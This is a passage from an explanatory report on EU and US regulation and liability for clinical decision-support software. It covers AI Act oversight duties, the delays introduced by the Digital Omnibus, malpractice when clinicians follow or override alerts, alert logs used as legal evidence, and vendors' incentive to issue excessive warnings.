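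The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Article 13 requires the developer to give the hospital clear instructions covering accuracy, foreseeable risks, performance for particular groups of patients and, where relevant, the training data. These instructions go to the hospital, so a clinician may still see only a score. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with suitable training. Software that only follows rules written by people, like the warfarin warning, generally falls outside the Act.

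These high-risk duties don't apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's summary gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. Most AI decision support falls under device law, so the later date applies to it. Systems that sort emergency patients by urgency are on the Act's stand-alone list.

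The European Commission could also reduce these duties before they apply. The amendment allows it to limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already contains similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

### Following bad advice and overriding good advice

Whether software counts as a device does not determine who pays when a patient is injured. In the United States, mainly state law governs malpractice. The patient generally has to show that the clinician gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused the injury.

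Following the software's recommendation is therefore not a complete defence. In a case like the 38-fold antibiotic overdose, a court would ask whether a competent nurse would have questioned so many tablets, even though the barcode scan had confirmed the dose. The hospital could share the blame for how it set up the software, and the vendor for a faulty design. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, which makes the outcome of claims against vendors harder to predict.

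Overriding good advice isn't automatically negligent either. Suppose a doctor prescribes naproxen to a patient on warfarin despite the warning, and the patient bleeds. The doctor has a reasonable defence if the alternatives had failed and the patient was taking a stomach-protecting drug and having regular blood tests. If the doctor had no such reason, the warning helps the patient's case, because it shows that the doctor had the chance to learn of the danger.

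The fourth condition for FDA's exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians can check the advice and use their own judgement, so a vendor can argue that the clinician made the final decision. A clinician might reasonably disagree if they had only ten seconds and a link to a long document with which to check the advice.

A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to give European patients a stronger claim against manufacturers. It expressly treats software as a product and will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Claims against doctors remain under national law.

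### Override logs as evidence

American privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data, and lawyers can ask for these records. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), for example, a New York court ordered a hospital to hand over the audit trail for a patient's chart.

Either side in a lawsuit can use an alert log as evidence. If it shows that the doctor closed the warfarin warning after one second and chose "will monitor", the patient's lawyer will look for the blood test, and Slight and colleagues found that there often isn't one. A doctor who clicks a reason without thinking can therefore leave a written promise that they did not keep. A short, true reason with a matching order is much better evidence for the defence.

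The log can mislead a court in the same ways it misleads researchers. It may show that a window opened but not that anyone read it, and systems that follow HL7's standard don't report ignored cards. A lawyer could present one override as reckless even though colleagues dismissed the same alert 98 percent of the time for good reasons. The high rate could also count against the hospital, because it suggests managers knew the alert wasn't working and left it on.

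### Does liability encourage too many warnings?

A vendor has a motive to warn too much. A patient injured by a rare interaction that the vendor left out can point to the missing warning, but a patient whose doctor missed the one important warning among 50 trivial ones can hardly prove that the trivial ones caused the mistake. American law also generally lets drug and device makers meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor, which encourages them to put every known danger in writing.

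When an alert does more harm than good, as the related-allergy alert did in the earlier example, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, so a vendor that cares only about avoiding lawsuits has no reason to remove it.

Little direct evidence shows how much of the alert burden comes from this motive. Vendors also include weak warnings because data on how often a drug interaction causes harm are scarce, and because they don't know which patients a hospital treats. Excessive warnings carry some legal risk too, since a patient's lawyer can argue that the software hid the important one among the others.

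Hospitals can switch off many of these alerts, but they are then responsible for defending that decision. Their defense is stronger if a committee of clinicians records the evidence, the reason and the plan for checking that patients remain safe. For example, the Kaiser Permanente region that removed its cephalosporin warning could cite the reassuring comparison described earlier.
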